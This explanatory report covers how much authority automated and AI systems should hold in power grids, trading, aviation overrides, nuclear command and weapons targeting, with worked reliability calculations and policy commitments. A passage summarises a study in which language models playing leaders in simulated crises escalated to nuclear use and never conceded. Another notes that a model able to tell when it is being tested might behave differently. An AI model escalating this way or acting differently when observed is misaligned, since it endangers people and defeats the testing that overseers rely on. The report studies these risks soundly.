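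For **missile warning**, the AI may collect and sort the data automatically. It then presents a few possible explanations, such as an attack, a satellite launch or a sensor fault, with the evidence for each, and an officer decides what to report. Seeing several explanations gives a hurried officer more reason to consider alternatives than a single assessment would, though some would prefer the single assessment because it is faster. Neither answer is a safe default, since a missed attack and a false alarm could both be disastrous.

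Power line protection has to be automatic because a short circuit can damage equipment in a fraction of a second. A relay detects the fault and disconnects the line. This is a protection function, a narrow automatic action that brings equipment to a safe state. Ghanem's rule, designed for software security, would probably let the relay act within preset bounds subject to a real-time veto, but the relay would finish before anyone could use the veto. People exercise control beforehand, when they choose and test the relay's settings. An AI can suggest settings for engineers to check. Letting it adjust them continuously is more controversial, and Thapa and colleagues warn that AI-driven protection systems could amplify a disturbance by reacting to one another.

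**Generator dispatch** means deciding how much each power station should produce. Operators can usually correct a bad schedule within minutes, and errors tend to show up in measurements of frequency and power flow. An AI could therefore carry out its schedules unless an operator stops it, as long as separate software checks each one against the network's limits. The argument for requiring an operator to approve every schedule is that a bad one can leave the grid without enough spare capacity, and nothing looks wrong until a power station fails.

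**Share orders** are hard to take back, but a small one does little damage, and waiting for approval would defeat the purpose of many trading strategies. An AI may therefore trade without approval within hard caps on the size of each order, the total position and the day's losses. *Metis AI* (2026) gives the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade, and an order like that should wait for a person's approval. One firm's caps may not be enough, because selling by many firms' algorithms can trigger more selling, as in the Flash Crash.

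Supplier payments get a stricter level than small share orders, even though they are less likely to cause a catastrophe, because waiting for approval does little harm when an invoice is due in two weeks. The disputed case is a regular payment of a fixed amount to a known supplier. Safin and Balta class a pending record as easy to undo and a payment as hard to undo, so the AI could schedule such a payment and hold it for a day in case someone wants to cancel it. Changing a supplier's bank details should be a separate entry on the list and always need approval, because a fraudster who gets them changed could collect a series of payments that managers had properly approved.

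### Who may change the level

A limit on an AI's authority does little if the AI, or a busy engineer, can quietly raise it. Human-factors researchers call the power to change how much a system automates "invocation authority". *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* explains that this power can belong to a person, to the computer, or to both through suggestions and approvals. In critical systems, the computer should not be able to raise its own level of automation, because every other limit would then depend on the computer not using that power.

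Ghanem always reserves several of these decisions for people, including changing the bounds within which an AI may act, replacing or retraining a model, and disabling a control. These decisions belong to a named owner who is independent of the team that builds or runs the system. The record for each action should give the current level, the reasons for it, the owner's name and the changes that would require a new rating, such as a new model or a new connection to other software. If the grid company starts feeding the model's forecasts directly into its scheduling software, the model gains authority even though its permissions haven't changed.

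Operators may need to lower a system's level of authority immediately, for example by switching a faulty dispatch model to advice only. Letting them do this without the owner's consent is reasonable when a person can take over the work. But nobody can take over from a relay that has to act in a fraction of a second, so switching it off needs a stricter rule.

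## Deciding when automation should overrule the operator

Short circuits on power lines and some hazards in aircraft and reactors leave no time for a person to approve a response, which is hard to reconcile with the common demand that a human always have the last word. Operators can also be mistaken, unconscious or, very rarely, intent on doing harm. But letting a machine overrule them still gives it authority, and two airliners crashed after software kept acting against their pilots.

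### Accidents that an override might have prevented

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby traffic and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend when two aircraft are about to collide. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, sets out the sequence. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev crew had already begun to descend and continued, although their copilot questioned this twice.

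The controller was in a poor position to make the final decision. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him because the phone lines were down. Yet the Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS even when it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

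TCAS only gives instructions, so under this rule it overrules the controller while the pilot still flies the aircraft. A fixed priority matters here because the two aircraft's manoeuvres depend on each other. A crew that uses its own judgement can cause a collision even if the other crew responds correctly.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators overrode them and cut back the flow because they believed, from an instrument reading, that the system held too much water. Part of the reactor core melted, though nobody died.

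Locking the pumps on might have prevented the meltdown, but a better instrument might have too. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, reviewed 37 accidents and attributed the meltdown to failures in design, procedures, management, training and regulation. In almost every case they blamed poor design of how people and machines worked together, not a random failure of either. An operator's mistake is therefore weak evidence for an override unless the designers have also considered giving the operator better information.

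An unconscious pilot cannot respond to instruments. Since late 2014, some US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. Defence Blog's *Lockheed Martin's GCAS technology saved 10 pilots and 9 F-16 fighters* explains that the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Airman's *Point of Recovery* (2016) describes a student who blacked out in a tight turn and fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor radioed him to recover, but he could not respond. The system pulled the aircraft out of its dive with less than four seconds left before a fatal crash.

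The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the anti-crash system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Taiwan plans to install it on all its F-16Vs by 2028. Taiwanese lawmakers pressed for faster installation after a pilot disappeared in a crash in January 2026, but Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) notes that a computer failure may have caused the crash. If so, an override that relied on the failed computer might not have saved him.

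A pilot may also intend to crash. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot waited until the captain left the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The aircraft hit the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board. Ground warnings sounded for the last 25 seconds, but a warning cannot stop a pilot who intends to crash. The captain could not break through the cockpit door, which was reinforced against hijackers. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in *Accident Airbus A320 registered D-AIPX operated by Germanwings on 24 March 2015* (2016) that no door lock can deal with threats from both inside and outside the cockpit.

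Letting pilots cancel an automatic override presents a similar dilemma. A fighter pilot can cancel the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), and a co-pilot set on crashing could do the same if an airliner had such a system. An override that he could not cancel might save the passengers, but it would also leave an honest pilot unable to stop it if it misfired.

### The 737 MAX crashes

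Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing had added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling, not to correct pilots' mistakes. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

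The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* analyses the crashes. On the Lion Air flight, the automatic nose-down commands came more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each one, but the last few only partly.

In principle, the pilots could always override the system. They could reverse each command with switches on the control wheel, or disconnect the system with two other switches. A different crew had disconnected it on the same aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew apparently disconnected it too, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they struggled to control it. Based on the flight data, someone then seems to have switched the system back on.

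Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately. Its simulator tests reproduced the unwanted movement but not the stick shaking and conflicting speed and altitude readings that a faulty sensor would also cause. The NTSB found that these extra signals can increase pilots' workload, and that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. The House Transportation Committee also criticised Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS. A person who does not know what to cancel has little effective authority over an automated system, even with a cancel switch.

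### A rule for when to automate

An override makes sense if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes. Suppose a system detects a possible hazard and can either act or leave the matter to a person. Four quantities are relevant:

- h is the chance that the hazard is real, given that the system has detected one.
- m is the chance that the person fails to act in time when the hazard is real.
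- C is the harm that the action would avert.
- F is the cost of acting on a false alarm.

If the system leaves the matter to the person, the expected loss is h · m · C, because harm occurs only if the hazard is real and the person misses it. If the system acts, it averts that harm but pays F whenever the alarm is false, for an expected loss of (1 − h) · F. Designers should therefore automate the action when

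h · m · C > (1 − h) · F.

This simplifies the approach Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), which also accounts for the machine's missed hazards and the person's false alarms.

Consider an imaginary fleet of fighters that makes 10 million flights, on 100 of which the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The detector catches 99 of these cases and also raises 1,000 false alarms. That is only one false alarm per 10,000 flights, but h is still just 99 out of 1,099, or about 9%, because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose that pilots would fail to save themselves in half of the real cases, so m is 0.5, and set the loss of a pilot and aircraft at C = 100. The left side of the rule is then

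0.09 × 0.5 × 100 = 4.5.

If a false pull-up only startles the pilot, F might be 0.1, which makes the right side about 0.09. The override is then well worth having, even though about ten in every eleven of its actions are unnecessary. If one false pull-up in twenty destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot, F would be 5 and the right side would rise to about 4.55, which would eliminate the benefit.

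The calculation assumes that the automatic action always works against a real hazard and has no drawbacks of its own. If it works only 80% of the time, and the pilot's chances are otherwise unchanged, the left side falls by a fifth. The calculation also assumes that pilots do nothing harmful in response to a false alarm and don't fly more dangerously because they trust the system to save them.

Waiting until the last instant, as Auto GCAS does, raises h, because some apparent emergencies will have resolved themselves by then, and raises m, because a pilot who was able to respond would usually have done so already. The drawback is a smaller margin for the recovery.

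Estimating m requires data about people as well as machines. The US Air Force halted its ground-avoidance programme after the early 1990s, based partly on accident data that omitted pilots' flying hours. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician who reviewed the programme in 2003, added those hours. He told Airman magazine that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from slow reactions or incapacitation rather than combat or mechanical failure.

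Designers also should not assume that pilots are too slow to avert a hazard but quick enough to correct a false action by the automation, unless the two situations differ. With Auto GCAS, the situations often differ, because an unconscious pilot cannot avoid the ground but an alert one can cancel an unwanted pull-up. With MCAS, the sensor fault that caused the false action also set off alarms that made the false action harder to recognise.

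For a pilot who intends to crash, m is 1. But an override can stop him only if no pilot can cancel it, which raises F on every other flight. If a false action would be as bad as the harm it prevents, h has to exceed 1/(1 + m), which is at least 50%, and the fighters' detector reaches only 9%.

### What makes an override acceptable

The changes to MCAS show how designers can make an override safer. In its review of the aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2020), required changes that increase the chance that an activation is justified or reduce the damage if it is not:

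| Original design | Revised design | Effect in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares two sensors | Raises h |
| MCAS could activate again after each correction by the pilot | It activates once per event | Lowers F |
| Repeated commands could push the nose down further than pilots could counter with the control column alone | It stops while pilots still have enough control | Lowers F |
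| Safety depended on pilots responding promptly | Safe flight must not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure | Stops designers from assuming a low F |

A narrow override responds to a specific hazard with a specific action. Auto GCAS cannot choose a target or decide that a mission is too dangerous. This narrowness limits F and makes testing possible, because engineers can vary the speed, angle and terrain and check whether the aircraft recovers. A system that could take any action it judged necessary would have no comparable list of conditions to test.

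The action should also leave the equipment in a safe state, or at least one that a person can take over. A reactor shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the fuel still needs cooling, which is why the pumps at Three Mile Island mattered. Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in a climb. A trading halt stops new trades while people find out what went wrong. Effects on the rest of the system matter too, since a relay that disconnects one power line may overload others.

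Override authority should end when the emergency does. If Auto GCAS kept control after the climb because the pilot's judgement seemed poor, it would be supervising the pilot rather than preventing a crash, and nobody would have tested it for that.

### How reliable it has to be

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that should rarely have to act, each level sets a range for the function's average chance of failing when needed. The last column gives the number of consecutive successful tests needed to show, with 95% confidence, that this chance is within the upper limit for the level.

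| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The test numbers come from the "rule of three". If a system fails each time with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

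n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 1 in 10,000, n is about 30,000. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 47,000 tests.

By this standard, a record of rescues proves little. If Auto GCAS had faced only 13 real emergencies and succeeded every time, that would show only that its failure rate is probably below 21%. A list of rescues also leaves out any failures. So confidence in the system has to come mainly from engineering analysis and testing.

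Testing has limits too. Thirty thousand runs of the same dive do not amount to 30,000 independent tests, and results from one version of the software may not apply to the next. For functions that work continuously, the strictest level in IEC 61508 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years on one machine. This is partly why the standard also sets requirements for how engineers design, check and change the software.

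The figures in the table concern failures to act. False actions need a separate limit, as MCAS showed by acting when it should have done nothing. False actions can also be the harder problem, because an override may face a real emergency only once in several years but can misfire during any hour of normal operation.

### Could a learned system qualify?

Auto GCAS follows rules engineers wrote. A learned system instead gets its behaviour from training on data, and a general-purpose one, such as a large AI model, can do many tasks. Could either be trusted to overrule people?

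One argument for letting a learned system overrule the operator is that the operator may perform poorly. If operators miss half of all emergencies, a system that misses 1% would be much better, even though it falls far short of the strictest reliability level. About 300 varied tests without a failure would show that it misses fewer than 1%, and simulators can run far more emergencies than anyone could stage with real aircraft. Learned systems may also recognise hazards that are hard to describe in fixed rules, such as a person partly hidden by smoke.

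A low miss rate does not show that false actions are rare. To show that a system takes fewer than one false action per 100,000 hours, a developer would need about 300,000 hours of representative operation with none. Simulation can supply those hours, but only for conditions its designers thought to include.

Nobody can list all the situations in which a general-purpose model might decide to act, so it is hard to say what a representative set of tests would be. Developers also replace these models often, and each new version needs fresh evidence. The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently, particularly if it is misaligned.

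Recent flight tests show that AI control has advanced, but much evidence is still missing. In April 2026, an AI system flew the X-62A, an experimental jet based on the F-16, through 27 intercepts of a crewed aircraft, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes would only show a failure rate below about 11% in controlled conditions. The tests also covered how the AI carried out a manoeuvre, not how it would decide when to overrule a pilot.

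Certification of learned systems is at an early stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covered machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation. These efforts may lead to approval of narrow learned systems, but they are not evidence that a general-purpose model could meet the standards for a critical override.

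A more promising approach is to use a learned system for detection and a conventional safety function for the action. For example, a camera model in a factory could identify a person near a robot arm, and a simple, separately tested circuit could stop the arm. The worst the model could do through that circuit is stop the arm unnecessarily or fail to stop it. A fixed barrier or pressure mat could reduce the second risk. This approach doesn't work as well for an aircraft, which can't stop in flight, so the action itself needs strict limits like those the FAA required for MCAS.

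## Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

No government has publicly given an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and several have promised to keep that decision with people. But a leader considering a launch relies on sensors, analysts and advisers, and AI could influence the decision through any of them.

### From sensor to launch

In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and radars then track the missile. Officers assess whether it is part of an attack, and commanders brief the president, who alone can order a nuclear response. A command centre transmits the order, and weapons crews check that it is genuine before they launch. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

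Software already does much of the detection and tracking at the sensor stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a machine-learning program that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, which should reduce false tracks. AI could also look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Promises of human control rarely cover this stage, because nobody could approve every radar echo. But if a filter wrongly discards a real missile, the operator won't see it on the screen and so can't correct the error.

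When officers assess a warning, AI could compare the heat signature with those of earlier launches and combine it with other intelligence. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would find connections in satellite, radar and other data that analysts might miss. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which depends on a political and military context that the AI may lack. An officer might still make the official report, but a promise of human control does not specify whether that officer sees the underlying data or only the AI's conclusion.

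AI could also help advisers predict an enemy's reaction or compare possible responses. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, but that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" for now. The boundary between conventional and nuclear uses may be hard to maintain in a crisis, when staff are likely to turn to the tools they use every day. A promise that a person will make the decision does not settle whether an AI may choose the options that person sees.

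Nearly every promise covers authorisation, the point at which the leader gives the order. Even then, human control can rest with one person. The US president does not need anyone else's agreement to give it, so the promise does not protect against a president who is reckless or has been deceived.

The order then has to reach the weapons. Scharre and Depp note that work continues on AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack. A security tool that can block messages or disconnect a computer might delay a genuine order, including an order to stand down. A rule about who may decide to launch would not necessarily cover such a tool.

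US missile crews still have to act to launch a missile, and there is no public evidence that AI has replaced them. The promise to keep people in control is less clear for weapons such as Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, which would navigate by itself for a long time after launch. Someone would have ordered the launch but might be unable to recall the drone.

### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new US radar in Greenland signalled a large Soviet missile attack. It had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway. Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, were sceptical, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

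On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack because data simulating one had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing.

On 3 June 1980, US command posts received false warnings of incoming missiles, and the number of missiles kept changing. A faulty computer chip was inserting 2s in place of zeros. Bomber crews started their engines, but the displays at different command posts disagreed and the sensors showed no launches. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

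On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later said he had not been certain. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed an attack. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

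In each case people had information that did not come from the faulty component. In 1979 and 1980 that information came from the sensors, and software that compared the displays with the raw data might have found the error faster than people did. In 1960 and 1983 the sensor readings were wrong, so officers needed wider knowledge, such as where Khrushchev was or how a nuclear war might start. A modern AI model might use such knowledge too, but there are few real examples to test this on, and Petrov's reasoning would have failed against an enemy who did begin with only five missiles.

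### Why most alarms are false

Like the collision detector in the imaginary fighter fleet, even an excellent missile-warning system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the probability of an attack is 1 in 10 million in any given hour. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one peaceful hour in a million. If A is an attack and W is a warning, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a warning is real:

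P(A | W) = P(W | A) · P(A) / [P(W | A) · P(A) + P(W | not A) · P(not A)].

In ten billion hours there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of its warnings (990 of 10,990) would be real.

The actual false-alarm rate may well be higher. The three US incidents above occurred over about 20 years, or roughly one every 58,000 hours. At that rate, with the same probability of attack, fewer than 1% of warnings would be real.

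The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are still invented.

| Change to the example | Chance that the warning is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| An AI reads the same sensors and repeats their conclusion | 9% |
| An AI removes nine in ten false alarms and no real ones | 50% |
| A separate radar confirms the attack | 99% |
| A crisis makes an attack 1,000 times as likely | 99% |

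An AI that reads the same sensors adds no independent evidence, since reflected sunlight could fool it as well. It can still be useful if it interprets the data better and rejects some of the false alarms, as Northrop Grumman's program is meant to do. But a tenfold reduction in false alarms would still leave the president with only even odds that an attack is real. The radar helps much more because it can fail for different reasons than the satellites. The table assumes that the radar detects 99% of attacks and would confirm only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms.

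The last row concerns the probability of an attack before the alarm sounds, which no sensor can measure. A president who believes that a crisis has made war 1,000 times as likely will be 99% sure that the same warning means an attack. That confidence is justified if the belief is correct, but if the danger has not increased, the true figure is still 9%. An AI that assesses an enemy's intentions could therefore affect the decision more than one that reads radar data, even though it is further from the weapons.

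Unlike an unnecessary pull-up by a fighter, an unnecessary nuclear launch could start the war that the warning system was supposed to detect.

### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built a nearly automatic nuclear launch system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz explain in *Armageddon on Autopilot* that it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike destroyed the Soviet leadership.

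According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, it passed launch authority to a small crew in a protected bunker. They could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the system could automatically delegate launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. A human was therefore still in the loop, but would have had little information and no superior to ask.

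Supporters argue that such a system makes deterrence more stable. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them have a strong reason to launch as soon as they receive a warning, which may be false. If they know that retaliation will follow even after their deaths, they can wait until they are sure. By this argument, Perimeter could have made a Soviet leader less likely to respond to an alarm like the one in 1983. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system to deter an attack on Washington.

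But the argument depends on retaliation being certain, and automation is only one way to make it so. Missile submarines hidden at sea and clear rules for who takes command if the president dies also let a country wait without losing its ability to retaliate. This weakens the case for an American Dead Hand. Perimeter also introduced new dangers, since an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure might have looked like the aftermath of an attack. And because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, the system could reassure Soviet leaders but not deter American ones.

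A government could also use automation to make threats. Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of parliament and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike on NATO countries that intervene. Participants found the threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out, and were more likely to back down. People answering a survey may not behave like a government in a crisis, but the result suggests that a state could gain from giving up human control. This is a reason to expect some states to consider it.

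### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

How AI models reason about nuclear war matters if leaders take advice from them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended move and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear moves carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

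| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Signalling means alerts, posturing or demonstrations. Tactical use means that the model used nuclear weapons, but not in an all-out attack on the other country. Each model took a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7% is a single case. In that case, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but twice chose a lesser nuclear option that an accident turned into all-out war.

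Press coverage of the study often leads with a figure of 95%, but accounts differ on what it measures. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first reports that models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, then uses the same figure for nuclear signalling. Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games (20 of 21), and that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95%. The second figure counts use by either side, so an individual model's rate can be lower. Computer Weekly also misattributes Gemini's 79% rate of tactical nuclear use to GPT-5.2.

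The models often reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats did not work well, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne acknowledges the deadline games also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. But a real leader facing a missile warning always has a deadline, and a test without one could make an AI adviser look much safer than it is.

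The study cannot show how likely real nuclear use is. The game awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, so it rewarded some of the behaviour Payne observed. The models also played leaders whose profiles included traits such as "unpredictable" and "ambitious". No people played the same game for comparison, though Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The three models are no longer the most advanced, and newer ones may behave differently.

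Such simulations are more useful for finding ways an AI adviser could fail. If a model recommends restraint in one version of a crisis and a nuclear strike in another that differs only in its deadline, officials have a specific reason not to rely on it. Measuring how often that happens would require many more than 21 games, and those games should include human players and rules that do not reward escalation.

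### What governments have promised

The main commitments differ in how much of the chain they cover.

| Date | Commitment | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Executive policy |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
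| December 2024 | US defence authorisation law for 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions" | Statement of policy in law |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems that include AI | Non-binding resolution, with 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions |
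| November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | Disputed scope, described below | Spoken understanding |

The word "informing" makes the 2022 policy broader than the Biden–Xi statement. The statement requires only that a person make the final decision, so an AI could assess the warning and choose the president's options with nobody checking its work. The 2022 policy would require a person in those earlier steps too if they were "critical", a term it does not define. A later administration can also replace the policy without asking Congress.

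Scharre and Depp call China's agreement in 2024 a valuable first step. The UN resolution is broader because it covers whole command systems, but the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, voted against it. Human control was already part of US law, so the US vote was not a simple rejection of it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US account of their understanding comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to the television channel CNBC the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons in describing the agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*,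 2026).

The Chinese account is much less specific. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. The report does not present this as an agreement or mention military decisions. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* records that Xi had already used almost the same words at the White House in September, so they are not evidence of a new concession.

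VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On Bessent's account, a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action, but it is unclear whether raising the alert level of nuclear forces would. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a person who only receives the AI's recommendation is still involved.

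The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The false alarms suggest some possible safeguards. A government could require two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone presents it to the leader as real, and give warning officers access to the raw data as well as the AI's conclusion. It could also ban AI from ranking nuclear responses during an alert. Waiting for a second sensor would use up some of the leader's few minutes to decide, and other governments would find it hard to verify that anyone was following these rules.

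## Setting limits on conventional weapons and targeting

A nuclear launch takes one order from one leader, but a conventional war involves thousands of strikes ordered by officers of many ranks. Software may have done most of the targeting work before any of these officers sees a target. A limit on AI authority therefore has to specify which parts of a strike must be left to a person. This is hardest when that person acts hours before the weapon finds a target, or when they have only seconds to object.

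### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an army unit wants to use armed drones against a rocket launcher hidden in farmland.

| Step | What an AI system could do | What a person could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search drone video for vehicles | Choosing where to search |
| Identify | Classify one vehicle as a rocket launcher | Checking the video against other intelligence |
| Select | Pick that vehicle as the target | Choosing the target |
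| Approve | Apply preset rules about when to attack | Judging whether the attack is lawful and worth the risk to civilians |
| Strike | Fly the drone to the target and detonate it | Deciding when to launch |
| Call off | Abort if a civilian car appears | Ordering an abort |

Under US policy, a drone is semi-autonomous if an officer picks out a rocket launcher on a screen for it to attack, even if software found the launcher, tracked it and guided the drone to it. If the officer instead sends drones to destroy any rocket launcher they come across, the drones are autonomous because they select their own targets. A drone is still semi-autonomous if the officer selects a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is not specific enough. By this test, Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s that circles over an area and dives at enemy radars, is autonomous.

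An officer can also approve an area and a period instead of a specific target. For example, the officer might check that a five-kilometre square is empty of civilians, then authorise attacks on any launcher inside it for forty minutes. But a family could drive in after thirty minutes. The larger the area and the longer the period, the less the officer knows about who or what will be there when the drones attack.

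Calling off a strike usually depends on a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. The safest option is to fly to an empty field, but an enemy with a good jammer could then defeat every attack. If the drone continues the strike instead, its operators can't call it off.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version.

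Other provisions make the phrase more specific, though a commander could meet them all without seeing the target. Operators need training, a display that shows which actions are theirs and which the weapon will take, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or request further instructions. The military must also test it under realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy.

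Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials check the weapon's legality, resistance to tampering and risk to people who are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, intended targets or operating environment requires a new review, so approval of one model may not cover a retrained version.

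The review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that those systems target objects and not people. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review and the checks that go with it in cases of urgent military need, but the separate requirement for human judgment still applies.

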